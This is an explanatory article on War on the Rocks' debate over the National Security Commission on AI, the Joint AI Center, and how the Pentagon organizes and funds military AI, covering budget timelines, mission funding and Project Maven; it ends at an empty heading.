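# War on the Rocks on the National Security Commission on AI and the Pentagon's AI Offices

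## The commission, the Joint AI Center and their link to War on the Rocks

War on the Rocks is an American online magazine of national security commentary. Military officers, government officials and scholars write most of it for readers like themselves, under the slogan "For insiders. By insiders." A typical article is an opinion essay in which someone who has worked on a problem argues for a policy change. The magazine also produces podcasts and has a defense technology section called Cogs of War. From 2019 on, it published a continuing debate about how the US Defense Department (which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025) should organize, fund and speed up its use of artificial intelligence.

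Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 as a temporary advisory panel. The Pentagon opened its own central AI office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the same year and merged it into a larger office in 2022. The commission used War on the Rocks to gather ideas, and its final report gave the JAIC a leading role in getting AI into military use.

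### The center

The idea of a central AI office is older than either body. In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders who advise the department's leaders, recommended a "centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research, according to *JAIC*, a short note from GovAI, an AI governance research institute. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the board and later the commission. On June 27, 2018, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan signed the memo that established the JAIC. He wanted it to deliver AI tools faster, spread their effect across the department and coordinate its existing AI work.

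He placed the center under the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy. Its first director was Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who shares the deputy secretary's surname and came from Project Maven, an earlier effort to apply AI to large volumes of data from intelligence sensors. Shanahan (2019) described two kinds of project in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee that March. The JAIC's own teams led "national mission initiatives," which dealt with problems that several services shared. Early examples were predicting when Army H-60 helicopters would need maintenance, helping with wildfires and hurricanes, and detecting intruders on the department's networks. "Component mission initiatives" belonged to a single service or agency, which ran the work itself with money, tools and advice from the center. Longer-term research stayed with the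 undersecretary for research and engineering.

The center had little authority over the rest of the department. It was to coordinate all AI projects in the department that cost more than $15 million a year, but Shanahan told the senators that it would not control how the services carried out or funded those projects. It could press the services to use common tools, manage their data properly and test to a common standard. He expected the center to have a greater role "over time, when properly resourced". Much of the later argument is about whether it should have had that role.

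### The commission

Congress set up the commission in Section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report describes the commission's task as recommending ways to advance AI for "the national security and defense needs of the United States". The law required the members to examine topics including competitiveness, research, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics and data.

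Members of Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. According to NSCAI's list, for example, Representative Greg Walden nominated Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon Web Services, and Defense Secretary James Mattis nominated the computer scientist William Mark. Schmidt was the chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud, as well as academics and people from the national security world.

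The commission started work in the spring of 2019 and issued recommendations as it went, with interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020. It held five public plenary sessions and released more than 2,500 pages in response to freedom-of-information requests. The JAIC, whose standing the commission would propose to raise, served as the Defense Department's liaison to it.

### The call for ideas

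On July 18, 2019, the co-chairs went to the magazine's readers for help. Work and Schmidt (2019), in *In Search of Ideas*, asked for "original, creative ideas that challenge the status quo" and set out five groups of prompts:

1. How AI will affect war and rivalry short of war, and what might happen if the United States fails to develop strong AI for national security.
2. Which AI capabilities the government should build, and what kind of workforce it needs to do so.
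3. How research, infrastructure, acquisition rules and data should change, including whether new institutions are necessary.
4. Which international norms the United States should promote, and whether it should entangle its AI sector with those of its adversaries or pull them apart.
5. What to leave to private companies, how to educate leaders and citizens, and how to make national security AI trustworthy.

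The co-chairs promised authors that commission staff would read every article in the series and that at least two papers would earn their authors a chance to speak to the commissioners in person. The magazine's normal submission guidelines applied.

RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon, held an internal competition for entries. RAND (2020) reported that War on the Rocks, which it called the commission's "media partner on this effort", had accepted nine essays by its researchers, and that another journal, The Strategy Bridge, had accepted a tenth. The essays made different arguments. Rand Waltzman and Thomas Szayna warned that rushing to field insecure machine learning would create openings for attackers. Danielle Tarraf argued that the science of verifying algorithms was still inadequate, and Patrick Roberts wanted an "AI for Peace" program modeled on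 seventy years of nuclear governance. James Ryseff wrote about recruiting, where the department often loses to technology companies. Eric Lofgren's essay on how the Pentagon organizes and budgets for AI came out of the same call.

The relationship continued after the series. On May 12, 2021, two months after the final report appeared, Schmidt and Work were guests on the magazine's podcast. War on the Rocks described the episode, *Oh My, AI* (2021), as a conversation about leading the commission that covered a wide range of questions, including when the host could replace his editors with an algorithm. In the show notes, the magazine urged listeners to read the report.

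This tie matters when reading the magazine's AI coverage, though it is easy to make too much of it. The co-chairs wrote the questions, and the authors knew that the commission's staff would read their answers, which gave them a reason to offer recommendations the commission could use. Many of the questions were open. Work and Schmidt asked whether talk of AI in war differed from the talk of a "revolution in military affairs" after the 1991 Gulf War, and whether the choice between entanglement and disentanglement was a false one. But they took American leadership in AI as the aim. When an author in the series agrees with the commission that the Pentagon must move faster, the agreement is weak evidence that the commission was right, because the author was answering the commission's own question. RAND's tie was closer still, because the JAIC had hired a RAND team in December 2018 to support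 its analysis of the department's AI posture. These ties don't make the essays wrong. The essays' worth depends on the reasons and experience their authors bring, and several of those authors were plainly willing to say unwelcome things.

### What the final report asked of the Pentagon

The commission approved its final report on March 1, 2021, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). It ran to about 750 pages. NSCAI's *The Final Report* has 16 chapters, most of them with a "blueprint for action" that gives detailed steps. Much of the report concerns immigration, chip factories, patents and diplomacy. The part on defense centers on the goal that the Defense Department should be "AI-ready" by 2025.

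For the first half of that goal, NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* called for the foundations of widespread AI use by 2025, meaning a common digital infrastructure, a digitally literate workforce, and quicker ways of buying, budgeting and overseeing technology. The second half was for the department to give up weapons and systems ill-suited to AI-enabled warfare. A January 2021 draft, quoted in Global Government Forum's *US defense must have foundations for AI integration by 2025* (2021), specified that both the department's AI teams and its important industry partners should have access to the digital infrastructure.

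The second half was "military AI readiness". *AI and Warfare*, the NSCAI's summary of chapter 3, describes this as a force whose members have basic digital literacy and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. By the end of 2021, the department was to have set performance goals for AI readiness and defined the architecture of a joint warfighting network that all the services could use. The description of readiness is rather loose for something with a deadline, because a general could not tell from it whether his command had met the standard. The commission left that measurement to the performance goals the department was supposed to set for itself.

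Work went through the commission's main proposals on April 9, 2021, at a Pentagon press conference with Lieutenant General Michael Groen, by then the JAIC's director. He began with leadership, saying that those who did not follow the direction from the top "will be penalized" and those who did would gain resources, according to Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). To supply that direction, the commission proposed a steering committee on emerging technology, co-chaired by the deputy secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the second-ranking official in the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The committee would oversee a short, ranked list of technologies. The previous list had ten entries, which Work thought was so many that it amounted to having no priorities.

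The commission had recommended moving the JAIC out from under the chief information officer so that it would report to the secretary or deputy secretary. Congress put this into law, and by April 2021 the JAIC reported to the deputy secretary. The commission's final report then proposed making the JAIC the department's "AI accelerator", the office that would get applications into use at scale. One reason Work gave was that the commission judged China to be a little ahead of the United States at this. He also wanted an AI development team at every combatant command (the headquarters that direct military operations in a region or function), so that demand for AI would come from the people doing the fighting.

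The commission wanted a shared "digital ecosystem" that would give anyone in the department access to software, trained models, data and computing power. The JAIC was building the Joint Common Foundation, which was similar but narrower in scope.

The commission considered the shortage of technical people the greatest obstacle to the 2025 goal. It proposed a Digital Corps, modeled on the Army Medical Corps, to identify technologists already in government and place them where they would be most useful. A civilian reserve and a Digital Service Academy would bring in and train new ones. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work rejected the idea of adding only a few posts for people from Silicon Valley.

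Work said the department should spend at least 3.4 percent of its budget on science and technology. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, an appendix, lists the specific sums. The figures below are annual, starting in fiscal year 2022, and the commission labeled all its figures initial estimates.

| Proposal | Office in charge | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development | Defense Department as a whole | $8 billion |
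| Dedicated AI fund | Undersecretary for research and engineering | $200 million |
| Department-wide data sets | Chief Data Officer | $125 million |
| Fund for commercial AI in business applications | JAIC | $100 million |
| AI in logistics and sustainment | Deputy secretary's office | $100 million |

The AI fund is only a fortieth of the research figure, but it addressed a problem that concerns many writers on defense technology. A small company may build a working prototype and then find that no Pentagon office has money to buy it until a later budget. Many companies cannot survive this gap, known in the field as the "valley of death". Mac Thornberry, a former chair of the House Armed Services Committee, explained in The Hill's *How Congress must reform its budget process to compete against China* that the undersecretary could use the fund to bet on promising AI immediately, as a stopgap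 until Congress reformed the budget process more broadly. He denied that it would become another short-lived "slush fund".

The commission called the JAIC the department's accelerator, but the table also shows that it proposed giving another office the money to help new companies cross the valley of death. The fund it proposed for the JAIC was half the size and was meant for buying commercial software and adapting it for business tasks.

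### How strong a center

Work wanted a more powerful JAIC than this. FedScoop's *JAIC needs enhanced authorities to coordinate DOD AI efforts, Bob Work says* reports that he complained at an industry conference that the military was letting "one thousand flowers" bloom, with too many separate AI projects that would not add up to anything fast enough. He wanted the JAIC to set standards and lead on architecture for the whole department, with requirements decided centrally. His model was the naval reactors program, through which Admiral Hyman Rickover brought nuclear power to the Navy's submarines and ships. Rickover controlled the whole program, and the Navy fielded the technology quickly.

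Jack Shanahan, who had retired by then, replied that the comparison was apt in some ways, but that Rickover had a single focus, whereas AI is "more like electricity or networks". This seems right, and the commission's own account of AI supports it. Its members compared AI to what Edison called a "field of fields" and expected it in every part of warfare, from targeting to back-office paperwork. One office can master a reactor, but it is much harder to see how one could master targeting, helicopter maintenance and payroll. Shanahan's point is weaker against the narrower part of Work's proposal, because electricity and networks also depend on somebody setting common standards.

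Groen was happier with the variety. At the April briefing with Work, he used the same image of a thousand flowers blooming in the services and agencies, and called it good news. He proposed joining the services' separate development environments into one fabric, with the JAIC helping to coordinate. He worried more about culture and process, which he had named a month earlier as the biggest barriers to adopting AI, according to *Yll Bajraktari*, a page of Air & Space Forces Magazine's reporting on the commission and the JAIC. More authority for the JAIC would help with those barriers only if the services changed their habits when told to.

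### Is there a race?

The urgency comes from China. On the same day as Work and Groen's briefing, Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*, published an interview with Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University and one of the commission's sharpest critics. Writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, Suchman had identified six "unexamined premises" in the commission's report, including that the United States is in an AI arms race. She argued that people create arms races by describing the world in those terms and then investing accordingly. Once the commission had called the situation a race, more spending on AI looked necessary, and nobody had to defend it as a choice. She also questioned whether the country was vulnerable, given that it spent as much on defense as the next ten countries combined.

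She also did not accept that the panel was impartial, because many members came from companies or universities that stood to gain from government spending on AI. Moore and Horvitz abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Chapter 2, on the foundations of future defense, discusses the department's AI spending. After the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt put his own money into a successor think tank with the same staff.

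The commission gave reasons for its view. Schmidt and Work called China a peer in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications, and pointed to its plans, its resources and its stated ambition to lead the world within a decade. According to the executive summary, China could overtake the United States in the next ten years "if current trends do not change". Groen added the close links between Chinese technology companies and the Chinese military. He also cited economic projections in which AI would raise China's output by up to 26 percent and America's by up to 15 percent. These projections are poor evidence for a race, since both countries would gain.

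The other grounds are better. They show that China is a capable rival that has announced its intention to lead. Suchman's comparison of total defense budgets does not refute them, because a country can outspend everyone on ships and bases and still fall behind in software. Nor do the members' interests prove them wrong about China. She is more persuasive when she asks whether fielding AI faster would make Americans safer. Chinese ambition does not settle that question, and the commission largely treated the answer as obvious. It did give some thought to the dangers of competition. It rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons, but it recommended talks with rivals about AI and crisis stability. It also wanted the United States to affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

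## Arguments from organization theory and the budget process

Robert Work wanted a stronger JAIC because he thought that scattered AI projects would achieve little. Two essays that War on the Rocks published in August 2019 gave theoretical reasons to expect trouble with such a plan. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (2019), Andrew Imbrie, a former State Department policy planner then at Georgetown University, explained why large organizations resist new technology even when their leaders want it. Eric Lofgren, an analyst who had worked in support of the Pentagon's cost assessment office, answered the commission's call for ideas with *A Guide to Not Killing or Mutilating Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019). He argued that no central office could choose AI projects well and that the budget process slowed them down most.

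### Turf

Imbrie begins with March 1948, when James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, met the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Key West and asked them, "Who will do what with what?" The Air Force and the Navy were quarreling over nuclear bombers, and their agreement did not end the quarrel. Imbrie expects AI to cause similar disputes. He agrees with the Defense Innovation Board that the department is good at inventing things and bad at adopting them. He attributes this to bureaucracies' tendency to guard their authority, fight for larger budgets and resist change.

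This draws on the work of the political scientist Graham Allison, who described national policy as the result of bargaining among officials with different interests and unequal influence. Imbrie concedes that the early versions of the theory were too loose, because they took for granted that presidents have to bargain with their subordinates. He therefore names four conditions under which bureaucratic politics matters most, and checks AI against each of them:

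1. **There is no crisis.** In a crisis, agencies tend to defer to the president. In 2019 neither the United States nor China was making decisions about AI in the middle of one.
2. **Officials are working out a policy or carrying it out.** At this stage, agencies can frame the options to suit themselves or drag their feet. Leaders had already made AI a priority and 20 countries had published AI strategies, so Imbrie judged that AI had reached it.
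3. **Career staff make the decisions.** Few leaders understood machine learning, so they would leave many of the important questions to civil servants and experts.
4. **The issue is how to divide scarce resources.** Presidents give their own time to decisions about using force. AI research had to compete for money with other priorities while deficits grew.

Some uses of AI threaten a service more than others. Imbrie borrows a distinction from the political scientist Michael Horowitz between technologies that sustain the way a service already works and those that disrupt it. An autonomous system for managing battles threatens existing careers, whereas software that sorts surveillance footage is fairly harmless to them. His American example, also from Horowitz, is the X-47B, an experimental Navy drone designed to fly from aircraft carriers. The Navy never made it a program of record, meaning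 a system with its own approved, multi-year line in the defense budget. The example is weak because Imbrie does not discuss the Navy's reasons, and a service may drop a prototype because it costs too much or does too little, not only because its pilots dislike it.

Imbrie argues that entrenched interests and corruption at the top of the Chinese military help explain why it built up a mechanized land force at the expense of other capabilities. State-owned arms makers defend their own budgets, and little technology passes between them and China's commercial companies. Lower-level officials hide damaging information from their superiors. Imbrie also doubts that data on 800 million internet users gives China a military advantage, since an algorithm trained on shopping habits will not necessarily be good at reading satellite images. China's leaders, too, have to get agencies to carry out their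 plans, which tempers the commission's account of the race but does not refute it. Imbrie thinks Xi Jinping is committed to overcoming these obstacles, and Xi has set up a high-level commission to join military and civilian technology.

Imbrie does not discuss the JAIC, but his theory suggests that it would have little leverage over the services, because it had no control over their AI money and opened at the stage when he expects them to have the most influence. The stronger mandate that Work wanted would have improved the center's bargaining position, but it would also have given the services more reason to resist.

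### The jigsaw puzzle

Lofgren's objection to a central office would hold even if every service cooperated with it. He takes it from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who in 1962 asked how a group of helpers could finish a jigsaw puzzle fastest. Dividing the pieces among them would fail, because nobody knows which pieces belong together until someone has solved the puzzle. They would finish faster by working on it together in sight of one another, so that each can respond to what the others have just done. Polanyi thought that science progressed in the same way. No scientist understands more than a tiny part of it, but each knows enough about neighboring fields to judge the work there. He wrote that a central authority could "kill or mutilate" scientific progress but could not shape it.

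Lofgren argues that military AI has the same structure. Whether an application will work depends on local details, such as what data a particular sensor collects, what the robotics can do and how much automation the cybersecurity risks allow. No one person or office has all this information, and much of it doesn't exist until somebody tries the application. An office that picks projects in advance would therefore need to know what the projects are meant to find out. He concludes that people at the operational level should start projects, and that researchers should see and criticize each other's work and be free to change course in response.

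By this reasoning, the JAIC should not have been choosing national mission initiatives, the AI projects that served several services at once. Lofgren thought central offices were especially prone to groupthink and to neglecting alternatives. He wanted the JAIC to stop selecting projects, a somewhat different goal from that of Losito and Anderson, who argued in War on the Rocks for making it smaller. He also somewhat exaggerated its role, because the services still chose and paid for most of their own AI work.

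The argument is good, but it supports less than Lofgren concludes from it. Polanyi's helpers sit at one table and can see all the pieces, while people in the Defense Department have no such shared view. Eric Chase, a defense consultant and Marine reservist, wrote in *Breaking the Cycle of Incremental Acquisition Reform* (2023) that a program manager asked to look across the department for research that might fill a gap would probably be confused, because there is no shared picture of who is developing what. He blamed information systems that were never designed for continuous cooperation between services, and a culture of "my-mission-first". If he is right, somebody has to build shared infrastructure before Lofgren's scheme can work. A central office can provide shared data, computing power and common standards without choosing anyone's project.

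Lofgren also assumed that each use of AI would need its own data and training. General-purpose language models have weakened that assumption because many offices can use the same model for different tasks, so it makes sense to buy and host it once. Each office still has to find out which tasks the model does reliably.

The department's current policy divides the work in roughly this way. In a Department of War memo of January 9, 2026, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "Innovation cannot be centralized" and that program offices "own the last mile". He kept the JAIC's successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, as the provider of AI and data infrastructure for everyone else.

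### Nineteen months

Lofgren's more practical complaint is about money, and more about how slowly it arrives than about the amount. The department requested $927 million in dedicated AI funding for fiscal year 2020, less than one percent of its research and development budget. Microsoft had recently put $1 billion into a single AI company. Officials had to start justifying most AI projects two or three years before Congress provided the money. Lofgren quoted an earlier account of the valley of death, according to which a good project "may stall for 18 to 24 months, awaiting funding." In the meantime, he wrote, team members move to other work, outsiders add new technical requirements, and reports to management multiply. He thought past reforms had achieved so little because they tried to speed up requirements and contracts while leaving the budget alone.

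The official calendar bears him out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the budget cycle for a fiscal year typically begins more than two years before that year. Planners first set priorities. Each service then draws up a five-year spending plan and turns the plan's first year into a detailed budget. Suppose that a team proves an AI tool in March 2026, and that the tool needs a budget line of its own:

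- **March 2026:** The tool works, but the fiscal 2027 budget is nearly finished. The president sent Congress the outline on April 3, and the department followed with the individual lines on April 21, according to the Congressional Research Service.
- **The rest of 2026:** A service adds the tool to its five-year plan and its fiscal 2028 budget, which the department normally sends to the White House budget office in December.
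- **February 2027:** The president normally sends the fiscal 2028 request to Congress.
- **October 1, 2027:** Fiscal 2028 begins, and the money can arrive, about 19 months after the team proved the tool.

This best case falls within Lofgren's range of 18 to 24 months. If the team's backers miss the fiscal 2028 plan, they wait 31 months, until October 2028. Congress also often fails to pass a budget by October 1, in which case it usually keeps the government running on a continuing resolution, which extends the previous year's funding. The Department of Defense's *DOD PPBE Reform Implementation Plan* criticizes these resolutions for prohibiting new starts, so the tool would have to wait for a full budget. The armed forces spent all of fiscal 2025 under a continuing resolution. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing funding bills for fiscal 2027 on November 16, more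 than six weeks into the fiscal year.

On the normal calendar, Congress has the request for only about eight of the 19 months, and the executive branch takes the other eleven. Faster action by Congress would therefore solve less than half of the problem, and the department could shorten much of the wait by changing its own procedures.

### One account or many lines

Lofgren's remedy is mission funding, in which each military service or agency would request a single account for AI and its acquisition officials could move money among projects as results came in. The Defense Innovation Board had proposed a more modest change, a new appropriation for software. Under that proposal, officials could justify software projects within a year of getting the money, but each project would keep its own budget line.

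| | Existing system | Software appropriation | Mission funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Congress approves | A line for each project | A line for each software project | One AI account per service or agency |
| When officials justify a project | Two or three years ahead | Within a year | No separate justification to Congress |
| Who can move large sums between projects | Congress must agree | Congress must agree | The service's own officials |

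The Army's arsenals and the Navy's bureaus used mission funding until 1961. More recently, the organization that counters improvised bombs used it to redirect money quickly as researchers got feedback from troops. Lofgren preferred mission funding to the board's plan because separate budget lines may require dozens of offices to get involved in a project even if they have little or no part in running it.

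The department later tested the software appropriation in a pilot that combined research, procurement and operating money. Lofgren praised the pilot but described a drawback in *Is software showing the cracks in DoD's industrial age system?*, a post on his blog, Acquisition Talk. Managers could spend the money in an operating account fairly freely within a broad purpose, and the median operating account in the fiscal 2021 budget held $215 million, compared with only $29 million for the median research line. Moving a software program from an operating account to a research line could therefore help that program but leave the department as a whole with less room to shift money.

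The department has little freedom to move money when a budget line is small. For fiscal 2026, it needs Congress's approval to move more than $15 million or 20 percent of a research line, whichever is less, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*. On a $29 million line, the limit is $5.8 million.

Members of Congress want the budget lines because they use them to control spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee argued in its *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) that oversight makes the services analyze risks and talk to industry before they move money. It gave the F-35 fighter as an example. The program's managers had repeatedly moved money, hundreds of millions of dollars in all, to cover delays in one set of upgrades, and much of it came from work on the engine. Managers with flexible money may do the same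 with AI and rescue a failing project instead of backing a promising one. The committee also said that it usually approves transfers promptly when the department justifies them properly, and that much of the delay comes from waiting for the department to send the details.

Lofgren accepts that policymakers would not see detailed plans under mission funding. He proposes control after the fact, using cost accounting and operational tests to show what the money bought. This is the weakest part of his case, because Congress would have to give up its power to stop a project beforehand in return for reports from a department it already finds slow to supply information.

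Congress ran a rough test of looser funding in 2025, when it gave the department about $156 billion in a one-time budget law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law named purposes and amounts but did not tie them to individual budget lines the way a normal defense bill does. Senators complained in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that after almost a year the department had committed only half of the money, a slower rate than for ordinary appropriations. The slow pace suggests that removing budget lines is not enough to make a slow organization fast. It does not refute Lofgren, because the department had until 2029 to commit the money, and much of it had nothing to do with AI or small experiments.

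### Portfolios and the transition fund

Later War on the Rocks articles sought a middle way between a single account and a separate budget line for every project. Chase described the budget as one of three connected gears, along with the process that decides what the military needs and the process for buying it. Fixing one would achieve little if the others didn't change. For instance, once a project becomes a program of record, officials freeze its requirements and have little reason to look for anything better. He proposed that managers oversee portfolios of related programs, with money they could move within each portfolio and regular openings for new technology. He also suggested that Congress fund programs for two or three years at a time. This would avoid annual approvals, but without the portfolios it would keep the same plans in place for longer.

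Chase addressed his essay to a commission that Congress had set up to study the Pentagon's budget process. In March 2024 the commission recommended replacing the process. On November 7, 2025, Hegseth announced an overhaul of acquisition. Along with *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform*, the Department of War published memos and a strategy that set out the changes. Portfolio acquisition executives would take charge of whole groups of programs, and Hegseth said they would move money from faltering programs to better ones.

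A month later, in *Acquisition Reform vs. Congress* (2025), former congressional aide Matt Vallone warned that the appropriations committees would be the biggest obstacle. He pointed to fiscal 2021, when appropriators objected to an Air Force plan to consolidate about $955 million of research money into six broad budget lines. They wrote that such flexibility presumed trust between the two branches and added, "This presumption presently is false." In 2025 the Army asked to combine its budget lines for drones, counter-drone systems and electronic warfare. Neither chamber's draft bill funded the proposal, and Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll spoke of a "holy war" over one percent of his budget. Vallone advised the department to start small, perhaps with small drones, and build trust.

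The final act for fiscal 2026 was better for the Army than Vallone had expected. Congress granted all 13 consolidations the Army had asked for, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's published account of the agreement. Congress refused to let the Army move larger sums between lines without notice, and told the services not to ask again. The Army still gained flexibility, because managers can shift money freely inside a broad line. Breaking Defense's *Army C2 to see more budget line consolidation in FY27* (2026) reports that the Army said in March 2026 it would seek the same treatment for its command and control programs. Appropriators seem willing to approve broader lines case by case when a service explains what it will do with them. Winning their approval for a single account covering all of a service's AI would be much harder.

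To address the valley of death, Hegseth's memo of January 2026 requires every portfolio executive, from fiscal 2028, to set aside an "innovation insertion increment", money for getting new capabilities into use quickly. In *Can a New Bridge Finally Save the Pentagon's Best Ideas?*, Isobel Porteous (2026), head of business development at the company EarthTraq, proposed that the money go only to technology that had already reached an operational prototype with private or other government funding. Executives would then be investing in proven technology rather than betting on research.

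One of her examples is a $35,000 attack drone that American forces used against Iran in February 2026. SpektreWorks, a startup in Arizona, took it from unveiling to combat in seven months. The company's $30 million contract came from a special fund belonging to the undersecretary for research and engineering, not from a program office. The case supports Lofgren's view that flexible money brings speed, but it fits less well with his view of central offices, because one of them ran the fund.

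The increment would change nothing for the AI tool proven in March 2026, since the increment's money also starts in October 2027. But the portfolio executive could pay at once for a tool proven in March 2028, whereas a new budget line would have to wait until October 2029. Another War on the Rocks essay, *Back From the Future*, argues that bridge funds do not lead to mass production, because only the services' regular acquisition system can produce and support equipment at scale. The increment partly meets this objection, since the people who hold the money also run the regular programs.

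Porteous acknowledges that this arrangement will tempt executives to spend the increment on old programs that are over budget, as happened with earlier flexible funds. She proposed public scorecards showing how much of each increment went to companies new to the portfolio, and suggested that Congress make such reporting a condition of the money. The temptation is greater than she allows, because the January memo lists "spiral upgrades" and component swaps among the permitted uses. An executive could spend the entire increment on improving existing systems and still comply. But the memo also requires budget submissions to show the increments, so Congress should be able to see the first figures in the fiscal 2028 request, due in February 2027.

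## Arguments from military history and from units in the field

In *Building Modern Screw-Sloops?* (2019), Nina Kollars and Doyle Hodges of the Naval War College describe what they regard as a classic naval mistake, which a manager may repeat by spending innovation money on upgrading an old system. In the mid-1800s many navies built screw-sloops, warships with a steam engine and propeller as well as masts and sails. Kollars and Hodges argue that these hybrids made full use of neither technology. Their main example is HMS Warrior, which the Royal Navy designed to be the most powerful ship of her day. She entered service in 1861 and was obsolete a decade later.

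Kollars and Hodges blamed indecision. They argued that armed forces in peacetime praise innovation but put off hard choices about it, and they saw the same habit in the Defense Department's AI strategy, whose public summary had come out a month earlier. The strategy endorsed almost every use of AI without explaining what the department would give up in exchange. For example, it promised software that would predict when equipment was about to break. Kollars and Hodges pointed out that this works best when spare parts are a few hours away, so it wouldn't help a submarine crew 1,000 feet down. The strategy also called for sharing data with industry, although the records were spread across many offices, and companies would be tempted to use service members' data for other purposes. They doubted that the chief information officer, who oversaw the JAIC at the time, had the influence to settle such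 questions. But they didn't want the department to rush, because experiments need time to separate luck from skill.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the hybrid was a sensible design for 1861. Early steam engines burned so much coal that a warship without sails could not count on crossing an ocean. Warrior, which was really an armored frigate and much larger than a sloop, aged quickly because guns, armor and engines were all improving fast, and a bolder ship of the same year would probably have done the same. The lesson for AI may be to buy what the department can afford to replace.

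### Two booms and two winters

In *The Department of Defense’s Looming AI Winter*, Marc Losito and John Anderson (2021) warned that the department was heading for an AI winter, a period in which disappointed funders cut money for AI. They based the warning on the history of AI, writing that the department had already been through two cycles of boom and bust, each of which ended in a winter. Losito was an Army warrant officer with 20 years in the military and special operations, and Anderson was an Army reserve officer who worked on military uses of machine learning.

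The first cycle ran from 1956 to 1973. Offices across the department tried facial recognition, translation and target detection, but only in one-off projects, and the underlying technology was immature. In 1969 the Mansfield Amendment barred the department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function, which cut off much of the basic research that AI needed. In 1973 Britain's Lighthill Report described widespread disappointment with the field, and funding dried up.

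The second cycle began after Japan announced a plan in 1982 to build computers that could reason. In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started the ten-year Strategic Computing Initiative. The services proposed software assistants for pilots, battle management systems and self-driving land vehicles. Losito and Anderson write that the Packard Commission, a review of defense management set up in 1985, then tied AI to programs of record not designed for it. Researchers turned from basic work to quick results on existing systems, and the initiative closed in 1993.

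In both cycles, then, demands for immediate military usefulness left little support for long-term research. That history fits oddly with their advice to let soldiers' immediate problems drive AI development. They answer that companies now sell the computing power and software that the earlier projects lacked, so the department no longer has to invent them. That is reasonable, but it also means that we can learn little from the old winters about the next one, and that their warning has to depend on what they say about the department in 2021.

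### The view from the team room

Losito and Anderson describe four obstacles, one of which is that too few commanders know enough about AI to tell a working system from a slick briefing. They want the military's schools to teach the subject and units to use an "AI Smartcard", a guide to the parts of an AI system, to help officers ask developers hard questions.

Losito and Anderson also blamed bureaucracy, arguing that central AI groups stood between users and developers and garbled what each told the other. They proposed shrinking the JAIC and the AI task force at Army Futures Command and moving their authority, decisions and money to operational units. Each service would keep small AI centers to connect units with developers, contracts and computing power. Leaders creating an AI office would plan from the start for it to shrink over time, like a computer program that deletes itself. Their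 complaint about central offices differed from Lofgren's, which was that those offices chose the projects.

The third obstacle was access for users. They suggested going into a "team room", where troops plan operations, and asking what anyone could do better today than yesterday because of AI. They wrote that the answers "are not encouraging." They proposed placing developers inside units so that the people with the problem could correct them as they built the tool.

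The last problem was integration with old systems. Program offices were adding AI cheaply to software that was already failing its users, much as navies had added engines to sailing ships. The Air Force had some early success with AI in its main intelligence-sharing system, then realized that it had only a set of separate demonstrations. Losito and Anderson called such projects "drive-by AI" because users had no way to keep improving them. They wanted a commission drawn from all the services to review old programs and end those that troops did not need. This proposal is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay because the commission would be another central body.

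Their evidence is thin. They do not say how many team rooms are involved, and they name no JAIC project that failed because it was too far from its users. Losito's experience is also unusual. Special operations forces work in small teams and have their own ways of buying equipment, and Kollars and Hodges described SOFWERX, a special operations workshop, as specially suited to Special Operations Command's preference for custom solutions. Placing a developer with every tank company or submarine crew would be much harder.

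Gregory Allen, a former JAIC official, supports the general principle. He said in DefenseScoop's *It's about the DOD* (2023) that repeated development with the end user was critical to software and especially to AI. He blamed the department's whole structure, its requirements and its budget process for making this harder. Shrinking one office would change none of these. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, from Georgetown University's CSET, also recommends that the service's own people take charge of AI, but under a senior AI leader who stays for six to ten years, which is nearly the opposite of a short time limit.

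### Maven as a model

Losito and Anderson's best example is Project Maven, which used a "field to learn" approach in which developers gave early versions to users and let the users' experience guide the next ones. But Maven began centrally, as a small Pentagon team that Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up in 2017 under Jack Shanahan. Its history is good evidence for working closely with users, but it does little to support shrinking central offices.

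Maven has since grown into one of the military's most important AI systems. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Jake Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, cites an official who said computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, had raised it to 5,000. Steckler adds that hitting targets faster had not brought strategic success in the 2026 war with Iran.

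Losito and Anderson ended by predicting that in 2025 either the department would still be offering platitudes about AI's promise or commanders would be giving "real substantive feedback" on what it had done for them in combat. The forecast is difficult to score because both could easily happen. It would have been more useful if they had named a task and predicted how much faster or better troops would do it with AI.

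### What a captain learned in Korea

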